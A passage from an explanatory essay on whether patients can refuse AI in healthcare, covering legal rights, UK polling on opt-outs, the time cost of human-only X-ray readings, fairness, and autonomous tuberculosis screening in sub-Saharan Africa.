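| Refuse AI altogether | Yes, where feasible | Yes, where possible | Only if the decision is solely automated, with exceptions |
| Human review | A physician should review every output | Protection from automatic decisions with significant effects | Yes, after a solely automated decision |
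| Second opinion without AI | Only as a human-only assessment, where feasible | Yes, where possible | No |
| Contest a result | Yes, and seek redress | Patients may oppose care that depends on AI | Yes, after a solely automated decision |

The law may change. The EU's Digital Omnibus package includes amendments to the GDPR that were still contested in May 2026, according to Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026). *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* describes a proposed EU charter of digital patients' rights, which would include a right not to be subject to automated medical decisions and a right to meaningful human contact.

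### What the British public wants

Most people in the UK want the right to opt out of AI in their healthcare, but the NHS does not have to give it to them. For King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), the polling company Focaldata surveyed 2,093 adults in March 2026 about four uses of AI. For each use, between 58% and 63% said patients should be told in advance and be able to opt out. For software that flags concerns on X-rays, 58% wanted an opt-out, 18% wanted only to be told, and 19% thought the NHS could decide without telling anyone.

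The NHS has no duty to offer an opt-out from AI that helps clinicians with a patient's own care. England's National Data Opt-Out covers only the use of confidential records for research and planning, though patients might think it also lets them refuse AI in their own care.

The poll did not mention any drawback to opting out. People might answer differently if opting out meant waiting another three weeks, or if they knew that the software found more cancers. People who want the option may not use it, and the survey did not measure how many would refuse AI. The public was also divided on using AI in clinical decisions, with 37% in support and 38% opposed.

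Another answer suggests that many people mainly want a second human opinion. Asked what should happen if an NHS-approved AI disagreed with their doctor's diagnosis, 55% wanted a second doctor to review it before anyone made a decision. Another 26% would leave the decision to their own doctor, 9% wanted to decide for themselves, and 7% would follow the AI if evidence showed that it was more accurate in such cases. A hospital could meet the majority's wish while still using AI on every X-ray, and it would need the second doctor only when the AI and the first doctor disagreed.

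### What refusal costs, and who should wait

Suppose a hospital reads scans for 1,000 patients, 5% of them refuse AI, and each human-only reading takes a specialist ten extra minutes. The 50 refusals add 500 minutes, or more than eight hours, of specialist time. If an AI-assisted reading takes five minutes, the specialist could have read scans for another 100 patients in that time.

The total depends on the share of patients who refuse and the extra time each reading takes, and nobody knows either number yet. If 20% refused, the hospital would lose 2,000 minutes. Ten minutes per reading may be realistic for a complicated CT scan, but it is a lot for a chest X-ray. The NHS does 7 million chest X-rays a year. If patients refused AI for 5% of them, the extra work would occupy nearly 40 radiologists full time at ten minutes per reading, but only about eight at two minutes. At two minutes, the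 extra work is a weak reason to deny every request.

Some of this time would be useful anyway, because radiologists have to practise reading without AI if they are to catch its mistakes. The WMA also wants hospitals to have written procedures for working without AI when it fails, and a hospital that can cope with a failure can also cope with some refusals. But it should give the X-rays of patients who refuse AI to radiologists who regularly read unaided, because a patient who asks for a doctor's judgement should not get a doctor who is out of practice.

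Refusals still take some extra time, and someone has to bear that burden. Charging the patient who refuses would be the worst answer in a public service, because a fee could stop poor patients from refusing while wealthy ones barely noticed it. Spreading the delay across all patients is fairer while it stays small, and in the example it comes to half a minute each. But the other patients, some of whom may have cancer, did not choose the delay.

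People who refuse AI might instead wait longer. Temsah and colleagues say that refusal should not lead to disadvantage or reduced care, but they also want doctors to warn patients that it may mean a slower review. These two positions are compatible if the delay comes only from the extra work. It is fair for a patient who asks for a human-only reading to wait until a radiologist is free, but a hospital that put the patient at the back of the queue to discourage others from refusing would be punishing that patient.

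Any such delay should be shorter when the case is urgent. If the coughing patient starts to cough up blood, a radiologist should read the X-ray quickly whether or not the patient has refused AI. Because the software has not scored this X-ray, staff must decide its place in the queue from the GP's referral, so the GP has to describe the symptoms properly. In an emergency there may be no time to arrange a human-only reading. Hospitals also need to decide in advance who can refuse for a child or an unconscious patient, since parents and teenagers may disagree about AI.

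The longer wait should have one exception. If the hospital has no good evidence that the software works for people over 80, an 85-year-old patient who refuses it should not wait longer than anyone else, because the hospital's lack of evidence created the problem. The hospital can apply this rule using its test data, without asking anyone to justify their beliefs.

### Human doctors for the wealthy

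If public hospitals offer no human-only assessment, people with money may buy one privately, creating a form of the two-tier service that the Council of Europe and the AMA's Leif Knight feared. For X-rays, those people might be paying for worse readings, since doctors working without AI have often done worse than doctors with it. Temsah and colleagues worry about the reverse, that patients who refuse AI could get second-class care. A health service should therefore compare the results of patients who accept AI with those of patients who refuse it, allowing for differences in how ill they were.

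Patients with money are more likely to pay for time with a doctor who examines them, listens and explains than for a reading done without AI. If other patients lost that time, the inequality would be much greater than if software helped to read their X-rays. A public service with limited money would do more for fairness by guaranteeing every patient a conversation with a clinician about a worrying result than by offering human-only readings to the few who ask. It could still let patients refuse software that is easy to leave out, such as an AI scribe.

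### Where there is no doctor to ask for

The argument changes where doctors are scarce. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes three uses of autonomous diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa. In Tanzania, software reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. Its main attraction is that it works without a trained reader. It can also run offline, so a clinic with no radiologist can use it even if it cannot send images elsewhere. In Zambia, software screens for diabetic eye disease and tuberculosis. In Ghana, mobile phone companies and health platforms run chatbots that ask about symptoms and advise people whether to seek care.

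According to Brown and Yamoah, patients in these programmes have no formal way to ask for a human to check the result, and those screened for tuberculosis in Tanzania are not told that AI read their X-ray. The danger is greatest when the software misses the disease, because the patient goes home untreated and may infect others. Patients it flags have further tests, which may reveal a false alarm. Brown and Yamoah worked from published documents and did not survey patients, so they do not show how often clinic staff explain the software or arrange a second look informally.

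One proposal would require every autonomous system to let a patient or clinician ask for human review before anyone acts on the result. It leaves to future research whether poorly equipped clinics could provide that review. Providing it there is the hardest part of the problem, because if a government refused to permit the software until each clinic had a reviewer, some people would get no diagnosis at all.

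In a hypothetical district, 1,000 people have chest X-rays, and 50 of them have tuberculosis. The software finds 40 of the 50. A visiting radiologist would find 45 by reading all the X-rays, but has time to read only 200. If a radiologist must read every X-ray before the patient gets a result, 800 people get no result. About ten of the other 200 would have tuberculosis, and the radiologist would find nine of them. The rule is meant to protect patients, but it would cut the number of cases found from 40 to nine.

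Reviewing X-rays only on request would take far less of a radiologist's time than reviewing all of them, and Brown and Yamoah's proposal can be read as suggesting this. The software could read all 1,000 X-rays, and the radiologist could spend the 200 readings on patients who ask for one or who are still coughing after the software has cleared them. These patients would probably include many of the ten people the software missed. A nurse would have to tell patients that a computer read the X-ray, that it misses some cases, and that they should come back if the cough continues. A clinic without access to a radiologist can still tell patients this and offer a sputum test to those who return.
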